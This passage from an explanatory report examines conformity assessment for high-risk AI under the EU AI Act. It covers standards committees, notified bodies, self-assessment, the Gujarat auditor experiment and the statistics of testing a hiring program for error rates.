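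The European Commission replied that it did not hold the information. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and a code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. In response to the charge of dominance, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the complaint, but the results are on a platform that requires a login, and an "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders cannot easily check either side's description of the committee.

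The committee does include representatives of other interests. Small Business Standards, which speaks for smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC, but that money has to cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery. The Commission acknowledges that the cost and length of the process still make it hard for such groups to take part.

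The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened the critics' position. In 2016 it held in *James Elliott* that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for copies of four standards, most of them on toys. The Commission refused because standards bodies hold the copyright and sell their standards. In March 2024 the Court ruled for the two organisations, finding that people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law that applies to them.

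The judgment covers finished standards. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so nobody has a similar right to see drafts, agendas or minutes, and that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies commercially. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho's April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the Court had not decided this question. The question matters because a finished standard shows what the committee chose, but not which alternatives it rejected or who argued against them.

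Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her decision does not settle whether legislators should have given this work to private committees, which is a question for legislators and courts.

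There is a good case for doing so. Writing a reproducible test for a hiring program takes people who have built and tested such programs, and many of them work for companies. The Commission points out that applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude those people. Parliament could not write the tests itself or revise them each time the technology changed. A common standard also spares small companies the expense of working out the law alone, and makes authorities in 27 countries less likely to reach different answers.

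The most important argument for standards written by a committee is that, without a standard, each provider has to decide for itself how to measure things such as its program's bias. A company deciding this alone is less accountable than a committee that includes trade unions and consumer groups. At the moment, the company is the realistic alternative to the committee, though critics are right that the committee has less legitimacy than an elected parliament.

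Transparency would be comparatively easy to improve. The committee could name its experts' employers and publish the reasons for its main choices without excluding anyone, although CEN-CENELEC may worry about revealing material they hope to sell. Broadening the membership quickly would be harder, since the influx of inexperienced members was one of the stated reasons for the delay.

Legislators left the detail to standards, the Commission says it may not interfere in their technical content, and the committee's draft standard on risk management leaves the hardest question, what level of risk is acceptable, to the provider. The committee's engineers have therefore not yet decided how much unequal treatment people must tolerate, which was the critics' main fear. A committee is suited to deciding how to count wrongful rejections, but the Commission could set the maximum number itself through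 common specifications.

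## Choosing the procedure and the assessor

The provider of the hiring program doesn't have to convince anyone outside the company before selling it, even without a harmonised standard for accuracy. Article 43 of the AI Act assigns a procedure to each kind of high-risk system. For some systems, it keeps the 1985 rule that a manufacturer without a standard must go to an independent body, but it drops that rule for most of the listed uses.

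### Who assesses which system

The table shows who carries out the assessment. It combines the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the changes in the Digital Omnibus. In the table, "standards" includes any common specifications the Commission may write.

| System | Provider fully applies the standards | Standards are missing or only partly applied |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, schooling, credit and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider | The provider |
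| Biometric systems (point 1 of Annex III) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | A notified body |
| A toy with an AI safety component | The toymaker | A notified body |
| A medical device with AI in a higher risk class | A notified body | A notified body |

Biometric systems here are those that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical characteristics or infer their emotions. If the Official Journal cites a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part. Since no harmonised standard yet covers the requirements for the system itself, every provider of a biometric system would currently need a notified body.

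Oddly, the same standards are missing for face recognition systems, talking toys and hiring programs, but only the first two need an outside assessment. The legislators explained in a recital that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety and other AI systems posed different kinds of risk. The Commission can later extend the notified body procedure, or parts of it, to the other listed uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

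Two special cases complicate the table. First, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, requires a system that is both a regulated product and a listed use to follow the product's procedure. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency can be both, and under medical device law it will usually need assessment by a notified body. Second, if a biometric system for the police, immigration or asylum authorities needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This keeps sensitive systems away from private companies, but the authority may later have to investigate a system it approved.

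### The two procedures side by side

The Act calls self-assessment "internal control" and describes it in four short points in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. The description of the notified body procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* is several times as long.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider checks its own system against Article 17 | The notified body checks it and gives reasons for its decision |
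| Technical documentation | The provider examines its own file and judges whether the AI system meets the requirements | The notified body examines the file |
| Data | No separate step | The notified body gets full access to training, validation and testing data where it needs them |
| Tests | No separate step | The notified body can demand more tests, and runs its own if the provider's do not satisfy it |
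| The model | No separate step | The notified body gets access, including to the parameters, if all other reasonable means have failed |
| Development and monitoring | The provider checks that both match the file | The notified body covers both when it examines the quality system |
| Result | The provider's declaration | A certificate or a reasoned refusal, and then the provider's declaration |
| Afterwards | No outside checks | Periodic audits, with further tests if the notified body wants them |

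Under internal control, the provider of the hiring program checks its own documents. Article 9 requires it to test the program, so the file should contain the error rates of 4% and 9%, but Annex VI does not require anyone to repeat the measurement. It also allows the people who wrote the file to check it. A careful company would give the checking to someone else.

A notified body could do much more with the same program. It could ask for error rates among applicants with career breaks, look for those applicants in the training data, and run the program on applications it chose itself. If the data did not meet the Act's requirements, the notified body would have to refuse the certificate, and the provider would have to retrain the program before applying again. But Annex VII doesn't oblige the notified body to test anything if the provider's own tests satisfy it. The notified body would also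 be no better able than the provider to judge whether 9% is acceptable.

### What the older product procedures examine

For regulated products, Article 43 refers to the procedure in the product's own law. Most of these laws use modules from the EU's 2008 template, which legislators combine according to the danger of the product:

- Module A: the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself.
- Modules B and C: a notified body examines a specimen of the design (B), and the manufacturer makes sure that everything it produces matches the specimen (C).
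- Modules B and F: a notified body examines the specimen and also checks the finished products against it.
- Module G: a notified body examines a single item, such as a one-off gas appliance.
- Module H: a notified body approves the manufacturer's quality system and audits it afterwards, without examining each design.
- Module H1: the same as H, but the notified body also examines the design.

Annex VII of the AI Act largely mirrors Module H1. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the procedures for every category of product in Section A of Annex I and found H1 available only for lifts and cableways. For the other products, manufacturers can often choose procedures in which nobody assesses the organisation, such as Module B with C, Module B with F, or Module G.

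An earlier section described a program that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance. The appliance's manufacturer can choose Modules B and F, under which the notified body examines a specimen appliance and checks the finished ones against it. This is a sensible way to find a badly welded valve, but every copy of the program is the same, so checking a thousand copies finds no more faults than checking one. The danger is more likely to come from a fault that the first examination missed or from the next software update, and Modules B and F do not cover how the manufacturer deals with either.

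Jacobs and colleagues therefore argue that an assessor of AI must examine both the system and the organisation, and must do so more than once. Nobody can fully predict the behaviour of a model whose workings are opaque, and a system that keeps learning may get worse after the assessment, so they consider a single inspection of such a system "inconclusive". It also takes time to see whether the company follows its own procedures. Internal control lacks this follow-up, because the provider checks its quality system once and no outsider returns to see whether it still works.

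Their criticism of the product route needs an update. In the original Act, Article 43(3) gave notified bodies access to data, tests and models under every product law but did not add an assessment of the quality system. The Commission's Omnibus proposal added that assessment and deleted the sentence about data, tests and models. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that this would create the opposite gap. Under Module H, a notified body could have approved the company without ever examining its AI.

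The final text closes both gaps. It requires an assessment of the quality system under every product law in Section A, restores access to data, tests and models, and adds the periodic audits from Annex VII. The manufacturer of the gas appliance can still choose Modules B and F, but the notified body will also have to examine how the manufacturer develops and monitors the program. The journal accepted the article by Jacobs and colleagues in March and published it nine days after legislators signed this version.

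A toymaker that fully applies harmonised standards, both for toys and for the AI Act's requirements, may still assess its toy without a notified body. Yet the new Article 43(3) applies the quality-system provisions to all these products, and those provisions are written for assessment by a notified body. Since the legislators also wrote that AI should not force a manufacturer into outside assessment, the sensible reading is that the toymaker assesses its own quality system. It would then have no audits to expect either. These changes do not amend Annex VI, so the provider of the hiring program is in the same position as before.

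### Who may act as a notified body

An organisation that wants to become a notified body usually obtains accreditation first. The member state then designates it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. Accreditors choose among several standards, depending on what the organisation will do. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers the standard for product certifiers for Annex VII, because the work includes a technical file as well as an audit. For some uses of Module H, it prefers the standard for auditors of management systems, but adds a requirement that the auditors know the product. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that these rules suit AI well. They have a stake in accreditation, but their praise is credible because they criticise the rest of the system severely.

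The designation of notified bodies will be fairly specific. The European Parliament and Council have added a list of codes to the Act. One set covers the product laws, another the three kinds of biometric system, and a third the technology, with separate codes for programs that process text, images or sound and for generative AI. A notified body could therefore be competent to assess toys that process speech but not medical devices that read scans. The list has no code for hiring, schooling or credit, because no notified body may assess those uses for the Act. If the Commission extended outside assessment to hiring programs, it would have to add a code, and the organisations assessing them would have to hire people who understand recruitment.

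Very few organisations are ready to act as assessors. DEKRA (2026), a testing company, announced in March that it was the first to be accredited for biometric systems under the AI Act, but accreditation alone does not make it a notified body. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned after the political agreement on the Omnibus that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate bodies in its sector and assess the devices. The association expects bottlenecks, made worse by the missing standards.

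Its members would profit from more time and more assessments, but recent history supports their position. The EU adopted its current medical device law in 2017, and in 2023 it had to give manufacturers of older devices several more years to comply, partly because there were too few notified bodies to assess those devices.

Notified bodies under the product laws may temporarily assess the AI in those products as well. Their member state must already have checked that they are independent of the companies they assess, have the necessary competence and employ enough people who know about AI. According to a recital, this power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026. Article 43 requires these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, but does not specify what happens while an application is pending. If the recital is right, the power will expire half a year before the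 rules for AI in products apply, so it will mainly help manufacturers that seek an early assessment.

The Omnibus also tries to speed things up by simplifying applications. An organisation can make a single application under the AI Act and a product law if that product law allows it, and a body designated under several product laws has to apply only once. These measures reduce paperwork but do not increase the number of qualified assessors. Engineers who can assess both a heart monitor and the data used to train it could probably earn more by developing such devices.

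### What an assessment costs

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2 to 4% of the system's value. The study behind these estimates also found that a company without a quality management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

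The figures are old, and nobody has yet completed enough assessments to correct them. They suggest that for a company with one product, the quality management system costs far more than the outside assessor's fee. A provider needs that system whether it assesses itself or hires a notified body, and the fee is added to its cost. Even if the real fee for the hiring program were €50,000, several times the Commission's estimate, a provider with ten customers could recover it by charging each of them €5,000.

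Such a fee would be a greater burden on small companies. The European Parliament and Council responded by letting small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises set up parts of the quality system in a simplified way, which only the very smallest companies could do before. Small companies can also use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. A notified body may then start with less information about the companies that have the least experience, although it can still ask for more.

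Delay may cost a provider more than the assessment fee. A provider that waits nine months for an appointment must keep paying its developers, while competitors keep selling older systems that are exempt. A backlog of assessments could therefore keep a fairer hiring program off the market while a worse one stays in use.

### Two regimes outside the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category called high-impact AI, which resembles the EU's high-risk category and includes hiring and loan decisions. A company decides whether its system is high-impact and may ask the science ministry to confirm its decision. If it is, the company must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible and keep people in charge of the system. The law encourages but does not require companies to obtain certification before they offer such a system. The incentive is the prospect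 of government contracts, because public bodies are supposed to prefer certified products. The maximum fine under the law is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

New York City chose the opposite approach for hiring programs. Since July 2023, an employer may use one only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish the rates at which the program selects people of each sex and ethnic group. An auditor who helped develop the program, or has a financial interest in its vendor, does not count as independent. The city does not require any particular result, so a program can do badly in its audit and remain legal.

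Although the law requires outside audits, researchers who checked the websites of 391 employers in 2024 found published audits from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law. It covers only programs that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own program does. Some employers may also have had an audit and decided not to use the program. Applicants cannot tell from an employer's website which of these cases applies.

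### Auditors in Gujarat

Who hires an outside assessor considerably affects whether the assessor finds what the company would rather hide. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where the law required many polluting factories to submit a yearly report by a private auditor. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the customer.

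The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the 233:

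- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to pay for real measurements
- engineers went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements

Audits under the old system were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Because the plants now expected honest reports, they also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

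The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Gujarat's auditors also worked under weaker supervision than European notified bodies, which must remain competent and impartial and are monitored by an accreditation body or public authority. The results therefore do not justify concluding that European certificates are equally unreliable.

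But the main conflict of interest is the same. Under Article 43, a provider may choose any notified body and becomes its customer. Annex VII requires the provider to declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which prevents it from trying several at once and keeping the most lenient. A provider can still ask around beforehand and apply to the one with a reputation for leniency.

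The Omnibus creates an exception that resembles part of the Gujarat experiment. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible and has the Commission entrust the work to a notified body, which the Commission can dismiss for poor work. The company still pays the notified body directly, but can no longer reward a lenient one with its next contract. The exception will cover few systems, mainly biometric ones, because hiring programs do not need outside assessment regardless of who supervises them.

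A harder problem in applying Gujarat's lesson to AI is that assessors may lack an agreed method of measurement. Engineers in Gujarat could expose a false reading because a pollution limit existed and everyone agreed on how to measure smoke from a chimney. If a notified body found that the hiring program wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants in the smaller group and a second assessor found 9%, the first might have been dishonest, or the two might have used different applications or different definitions of "qualified". Without an agreed method, even a well-designed system of repeat measurements could not show whether an assessor had been lenient or had made a different but defensible choice.

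### The breast implants

A notified body can also fail without wanting to please its customer. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. By common estimates, about 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and examined the design file. It inspected the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. It never tested an implant or examined the purchasing records, which could have shown how little medical silicone PIP bought. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

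Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice, answering questions from the German court, held that a notified body had no general duty under the old medical device directive to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies do their work to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages from them. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June. A French appeal court later found TÜV Rheinland negligent towards other women.

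The case shows the weakness of relying only on documents, as most of these visits did, because a dishonest company can keep excellent records. The EU now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. Annex VII of the AI Act, written after the scandal, provides for periodic audits and lets the notified body run additional tests during them, but it sets no interval and does not mention unannounced visits. A provider could show its assessor one version of a biometric system and supply customers with another, and the assessor would notice only if it tested a copy that a customer was using.

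In TÜV Rheinland's defence, PIP went to great lengths to deceive it, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud. But an assessment that works only when companies are honest adds little to their own checks.

### What happens when manufacturers assess themselves

Self-assessment has a mixed record, and the evidence about it mostly comes from organisations with a commercial interest. Toy Industries of Europe, which represents established toymakers, bought more than 100 toys from outside sellers on online marketplaces and reported in 2024 that about 80% broke EU safety rules. Its members compete with those sellers and may have chosen toys that looked suspicious, so the figure does not describe toys in general. The purchases do show that someone can put a CE mark on a dangerous toy and sell it to European parents from a place that European authorities can hardly reach.

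The testing industry's international federation made a more direct comparison. In the mid-2010s, it tested electrical household products and found dangerous faults in about one in six of those that manufacturers had declared safe themselves, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those that an independent body had certified. The federation's members sell certification, so they have an interest in this result. Even if every measurement was correct, careful manufacturers may be more likely to pay for certification, and their products might have been safer even without it. Finding out how much the certification itself contributed would require something like the random assignment in Gujarat.

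The trade association could at least discover these failures without the manufacturers' permission. Outsiders cannot do the same with the hiring program, because they cannot buy a copy in a shop, and rejected applicants see only their own result. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and, if necessary, test the program, but it first needs a reason to pick that program out of hundreds. The Act therefore extends self-assessment to products that outsiders can hardly check.

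### Whether hiring programs should have outside assessors

The case for leaving the assessment to providers is strongest in the short term. Providers know their programs, while an assessor who has never worked on recruitment might only check that the documents exist. There are hardly any notified bodies, and sending every listed use to them in December 2027 would create a long queue. A certificate from an inexperienced assessor could also do harm if employers took it to mean that they no longer had to watch the results themselves.

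These arguments weaken with time. Assessors gain experience by assessing, and they will gain none with hiring software as long as the law excludes them from assessing it. A provider can voluntarily hire an outside auditor, but the provider chooses the auditor, sets the task and can keep the result to itself, even if it is bad, unless an authority asks for it.

According to the European Commission page, Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend only "parts" of the Annex VII procedure to the other listed uses. For example, it could let providers assess their own quality systems and require an outside body to measure only the error rates of a random sample of hiring programs each year. Experts would judge a few hundred applications and compare the results with the provider's file. This would need far fewer assessors than a full assessment of every program, and no provider would know in advance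 whether its figures would be checked.

A scheme closer to Gujarat's would have a public authority choose the assessor and pay it from a fund to which all providers contribute. Article 43(6) probably does not authorize this, since the provider chooses the notified body under Annex VII, so legislators might have to change the Act. They would also need to decide how to count wrongful rejections.

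## Testing the system and judging the evidence

Whoever assesses a high-risk system works mainly from its technical documentation. Suppose the hiring program's file describes a test on 60 qualified applicants from the smaller group, of whom the program wrongly rejected five, or 8.3%. That rate is below the provider's own limit of 10%, but a test this small is very weak evidence that the program meets the limit.

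### What the file must contain

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the file:

1. a general description of the system, including its intended purpose, version and instructions for use
2. how the provider developed it, including the main design choices and assumptions, the training data, human oversight, cybersecurity measures, and all test reports, dated and signed
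3. its capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy for specific groups of people and any unintended outcomes that the provider can foresee
4. why the chosen performance metrics suit the system
5. the risk management system
6. relevant changes over the system's life
7. the harmonised standards applied or, without them, how the provider met the requirements
8. the EU declaration of conformity
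9. the plan for monitoring the system after release

The third point matters because the Act's rules on bias, according to Meding, mostly concern the data that go into a system. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias, but a specific duty concerning biased outputs applies only to systems that keep learning after release. A provider could therefore clean its data carefully and never check whom the program rejects. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for specific groups, so the 4% and the 9% should both be in the file, but the annex does not limit how far apart they may be.

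To calculate such rates, the provider has to know each applicant's group, and EU privacy law treats some of this information, such as ethnic origin, as especially sensitive. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council kept an exception that lets providers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only where necessary, and extended it to deployers. The exception already applies, so providers can use it to prepare for the high-risk rules, and privacy law alone is not a good reason to leave the rates out.

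Annex IV lists topics without much detail. AESIA (2025) gives more in a non-binding guide for companies in Spain's regulatory sandbox, where they test the Act's requirements under supervision. Each test record should include the date, the versions of the data and the system, the results and the signatures of the people responsible. AESIA also wants providers to write down their assumptions. In its example of a promotion system, the program looks for positive words such as "good" and "efficient" in text about employees. An assessor who reads this can ask whether managers use those words equally often about women and men.

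Somewhat larger companies, called "small mid-caps", can now also use the simpler documentation for small companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* page. A shorter file can still be good if it contains the test results.

### Following one requirement through the file

An assessor can pick a single requirement and follow it all the way to a result. For the hiring program, the line might look like this:

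| Step | Hiring program | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Appropriate accuracy (Article 15) | Has the provider explained what "appropriate" means in hiring? |
| Risk | A qualified applicant from the smaller group falls below the cut-off and nobody reads the application | Is this in the risk file, with the number of people affected? |
| Metric | Share of qualified applicants rejected, by group | Would the figure get clearly worse if the harm did? |
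| Threshold | At most 10% in any group | When did the provider choose it, and why? |
| Test | 60 qualified applicants from the smaller group | Are there enough of them, and are they typical? |
| Result | Five rejected, or 8.3% | Does it match the test log and the version on sale? |

The step from identifying a risk to choosing a metric for it deserves particular suspicion. Suppose the provider reports only the program's overall accuracy. If the smaller group's rate of wrongful rejection doubled to 18%, another 540 qualified people would lose their chance of an interview. But the employer receives 100,000 applications, so overall accuracy would drop by only about half a percentage point, which could pass for normal variation.

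Thresholds belong in the description of risk management because Article 9 requires them, although Annex IV does not mention them by name. AESIA wants the file to include minimum acceptable values for accuracy and robustness, and it wants providers to document trade-offs. In its example, the provider of a system that grants public aid accepts slightly more payments to ineligible families so that it turns away fewer eligible ones. The hiring provider makes the same kind of choice when it sets the cut-off, and an assessor cannot judge the error rate without knowing what the provider gave up to get it.

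The line is harder to follow if it runs through several companies. Kelly and colleagues propose that each supplier state what it guarantees and which assumptions the guarantee depends on. In their example, the supplier of a component that recognises traffic signs can promise that people will be able to understand the component's behaviour, but only if other suppliers deliver suitable documentation. A hiring provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model could ask for similar guarantees. It would have to read the assumptions closely, because a guarantee for CVs in English is of little use to an employer that receives them in Polish.

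### Limits that providers set for themselves

Article 9(8), in the text published by the European Commission, requires providers to define their metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. Otherwise, they could choose a result that looked good only by chance. Suppose a provider wants to show that its program rejects fewer than 4% of qualified applicants from the smaller group, when the true rate is 9%. In a test on 60 of these applicants, the program has about an 8% chance of rejecting two or fewer and so appearing to meet the target. If the provider tests ten separate samples of that size and reports only the best result, that chance rises to about 59%.

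Annex IV requires all test reports, so a provider that ran ten tests and submitted only one report would break the rules. But the provider keeps its own records, and Article 9(8) does not require it to file a test plan with anyone, so an assessor may never learn about the missing tests. Medical researchers had the same problem, and leading journals now expect them to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients. A provider could similarly send a dated plan to an outside body before it starts testing.

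Even when a provider sets a limit before the official test, it may choose one it already expects the program to meet. For example, it could notice during development that the program wrongly rejects about 9% of one group, set the limit at 10%, and then run the test. An assessor should therefore ask how the provider chose the limit, as well as when. The limit means more if the provider based it on how often recruiters make the same mistake than if it picked a round number slightly above the program's existing error rate.

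### Checklists without limits

Researchers began turning the Act into assessment procedures before it became law. *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) sets out a 40-item protocol, based on the Commission's proposal, that covers a system from design to retirement. Each item has a responsible person, such as a senior manager or a data scientist, and most call for some evidence. The company sets performance criteria at the design stage, then compares the model with them in training, testing and live operation. Setting the criteria first is sensible because people under pressure to finish a project are tempted to rationalise whatever result they get.

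However, the company sets its own criteria. A provider with a limit of 5% and one with a limit of 10% can both tick the same item, so it is hard to see how the assessments would be "comparable", a stated aim of *capAI*. For performance on protected attributes such as sex, the protocol requires only a "short description".

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) provides a more detailed map. It divides the Act's obligations into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and matches these with 66 ways of verifying them. Its tables list 53 controls, which concern procedures and documents, and 13 tests, which examine how the system behaves. Several of the tests only establish that someone else has tested the system. For fairness, for example, the assessor verifies "that fairness metrics are applied across protected groups", and the map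 contains no numerical limits for the results.

The researchers also applied their map to a system that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. Their table lists what the team did or should do, such as testing the system with simulated attacks, but not how many attacks the system caught. The entry under fairness is that the team balanced the data on different kinds of attack, which may well be good engineering but has little to do with discrimination against people.

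Buscemi and colleagues present the map as a shared vocabulary that specialists can extend, and it works well as one. An assessor could use it to notice that a provider never checked for changes in its data, but would still have to get the limits from somewhere else.

### A trial on facial expressions

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a working system, repaired it and assessed it again. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. The AI Act classes emotion recognition as a high-risk use. The researchers used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that covers fairness, reliability, transparency, human control, data protection, and safety and security. They had time to assess only fairness and reliability.

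The system tested was a rebuilt version, as close to the original as possible, because the original software was no longer maintained. It sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time. Testing also showed, as the accuracy figure had not, that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would give each of the four emotions if it couldn't tell them apart. The image collections had no information about people's sex, race or age, so nobody could have checked whether the system worked equally well for everyone.

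The researchers then built a larger model, added images and labelled them by group.

| | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | Not measured | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.6% |

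The two overall accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the real improvement could be larger or smaller than the difference between them. Still, the catalogue helped the researchers look for problems they might otherwise have missed, and they fixed several of them.

The verdict is less convincing than the repairs. The improved system passed on reliability because its 68.2% exceeded the 60% minimum, and on fairness because the gaps between groups were "within acceptable bounds", but the paper does not justify either threshold. Accuracy for the oldest people was far below 60%. Autischer and colleagues call this a known limitation, which they left unresolved because they could not find more images of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. They add that it would have to be resolved before the system was used elsewhere. That seems reasonable for an art installation,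 but it means that the pass depends on the ages of the visitors.

The higher confidence also has a drawback. If 78.7% is the average over all the test images, the model's confidence now exceeds its accuracy by about ten points. The map by Buscemi and colleagues lists 13 tests, including one for whether confidence matches performance, so using a second checklist might have revealed this gap.

The trial could not show that the system complies with the AI Act, as the researchers stress. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and they did not assess four of its six dimensions. They were also judging their own work, whereas a biometric system like this one would currently need to be assessed by a notified body.

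### How many cases a test needs

The hiring program's 8.3% comes from only 60 people, and another 60 would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the provider repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For five rejections out of 60, the interval runs from about 3.6% to 18.1%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The true rate could be 4%, the same as in the larger group, or 9%, or even 18%, and the test is too small to distinguish between them.

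To measure a rate of around 9% to within one percentage point, the provider needs roughly:

1.96² × 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,150 qualified applicants

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.01 is the margin of one percentage point. Because the margin is squared, halving it takes four times as many people. A margin of two points needs about 790 people, and a margin of five points about 126.

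That many cases can be hard to find. The smaller group has only 6,000 qualified applicants a year, and 3,150 is more than half of them. If 30% of the group's applicants are qualified, experts would have to read about 10,500 applications to find enough. Even at the €5 per application assumed earlier for recruiters, reading them would cost more than €50,000. A provider with several customers could pool their applications, although the pooled rate might not match any one employer's.

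Testing only whether the two groups' rates differ requires fewer people. If the true rates were 4% and 9%, a test with about 380 qualified applicants from each group would detect the difference four times out of five. So an assessor cannot call a sample too small without knowing what the provider wants to conclude from it.

The uncertainty also affects what "probabilistic threshold" means, which Article 9 does not define. The program's 8.3% passes if only the test result has to be below 10%, but the program fails if the whole 95% interval has to be, because the interval extends to 18.1%. The second reading is more demanding, but it gives providers the right incentive, since even a good program needs a large enough test to pass. If only the test result counts, a provider gains nothing from testing more people and may prefer a small test that could turn out well by luck.

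A system that makes no errors in *n* independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* × *p* equals 3. A higher rate would therefore produce at least one error in more than 95% of such tests.

Even if the program had rejected none of the 60 qualified applicants, its wrongful rejection rate could still be 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 qualified applicants with no wrongful rejections. For the same reason, aircraft makers cannot rely on test flights alone to show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours. They would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying.

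The trials also have to be independent. A provider might take ten real CVs, change the names and addresses, and produce 300 test cases. The program will probably treat most versions of the same CV alike, so the test covers only ten careers, and the rule of three would make the result look far more certain than it is.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

A large sample doesn't help if the test measures the wrong property. In the hiring example, the result depends on who counts as qualified. The easiest method is to use past decisions and count anyone recruiters invited to an interview as qualified, but the test then measures agreement with recruiters. If they tended to reject people with career breaks and the program learned to do the same, it would score well.

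Asking experts to judge the applications again is better, but even a low error rate among the experts can have a large effect. Suppose they recognise all 30,000 qualified applicants but also mark 5% of the 70,000 unqualified ones as qualified, which adds 3,500 people. If the program rejects 90% of those 3,500, it will seem to have wrongly rejected 4,650 of 33,500 people, or 14% instead of the true 5%. An assessor should therefore check how often two experts disagreed about the same application.

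This problem is more fundamental in emotion recognition. The trial measured how often the model agreed with the labels on photographs, and a label records how a face looks to someone else. Viewers of the film may feel afraid without showing it. A recital of the AI Act mentions serious concerns about the scientific basis of inferring emotions, since people express them differently across cultures and situations. Measuring accuracy against labelled photographs cannot settle those concerns.

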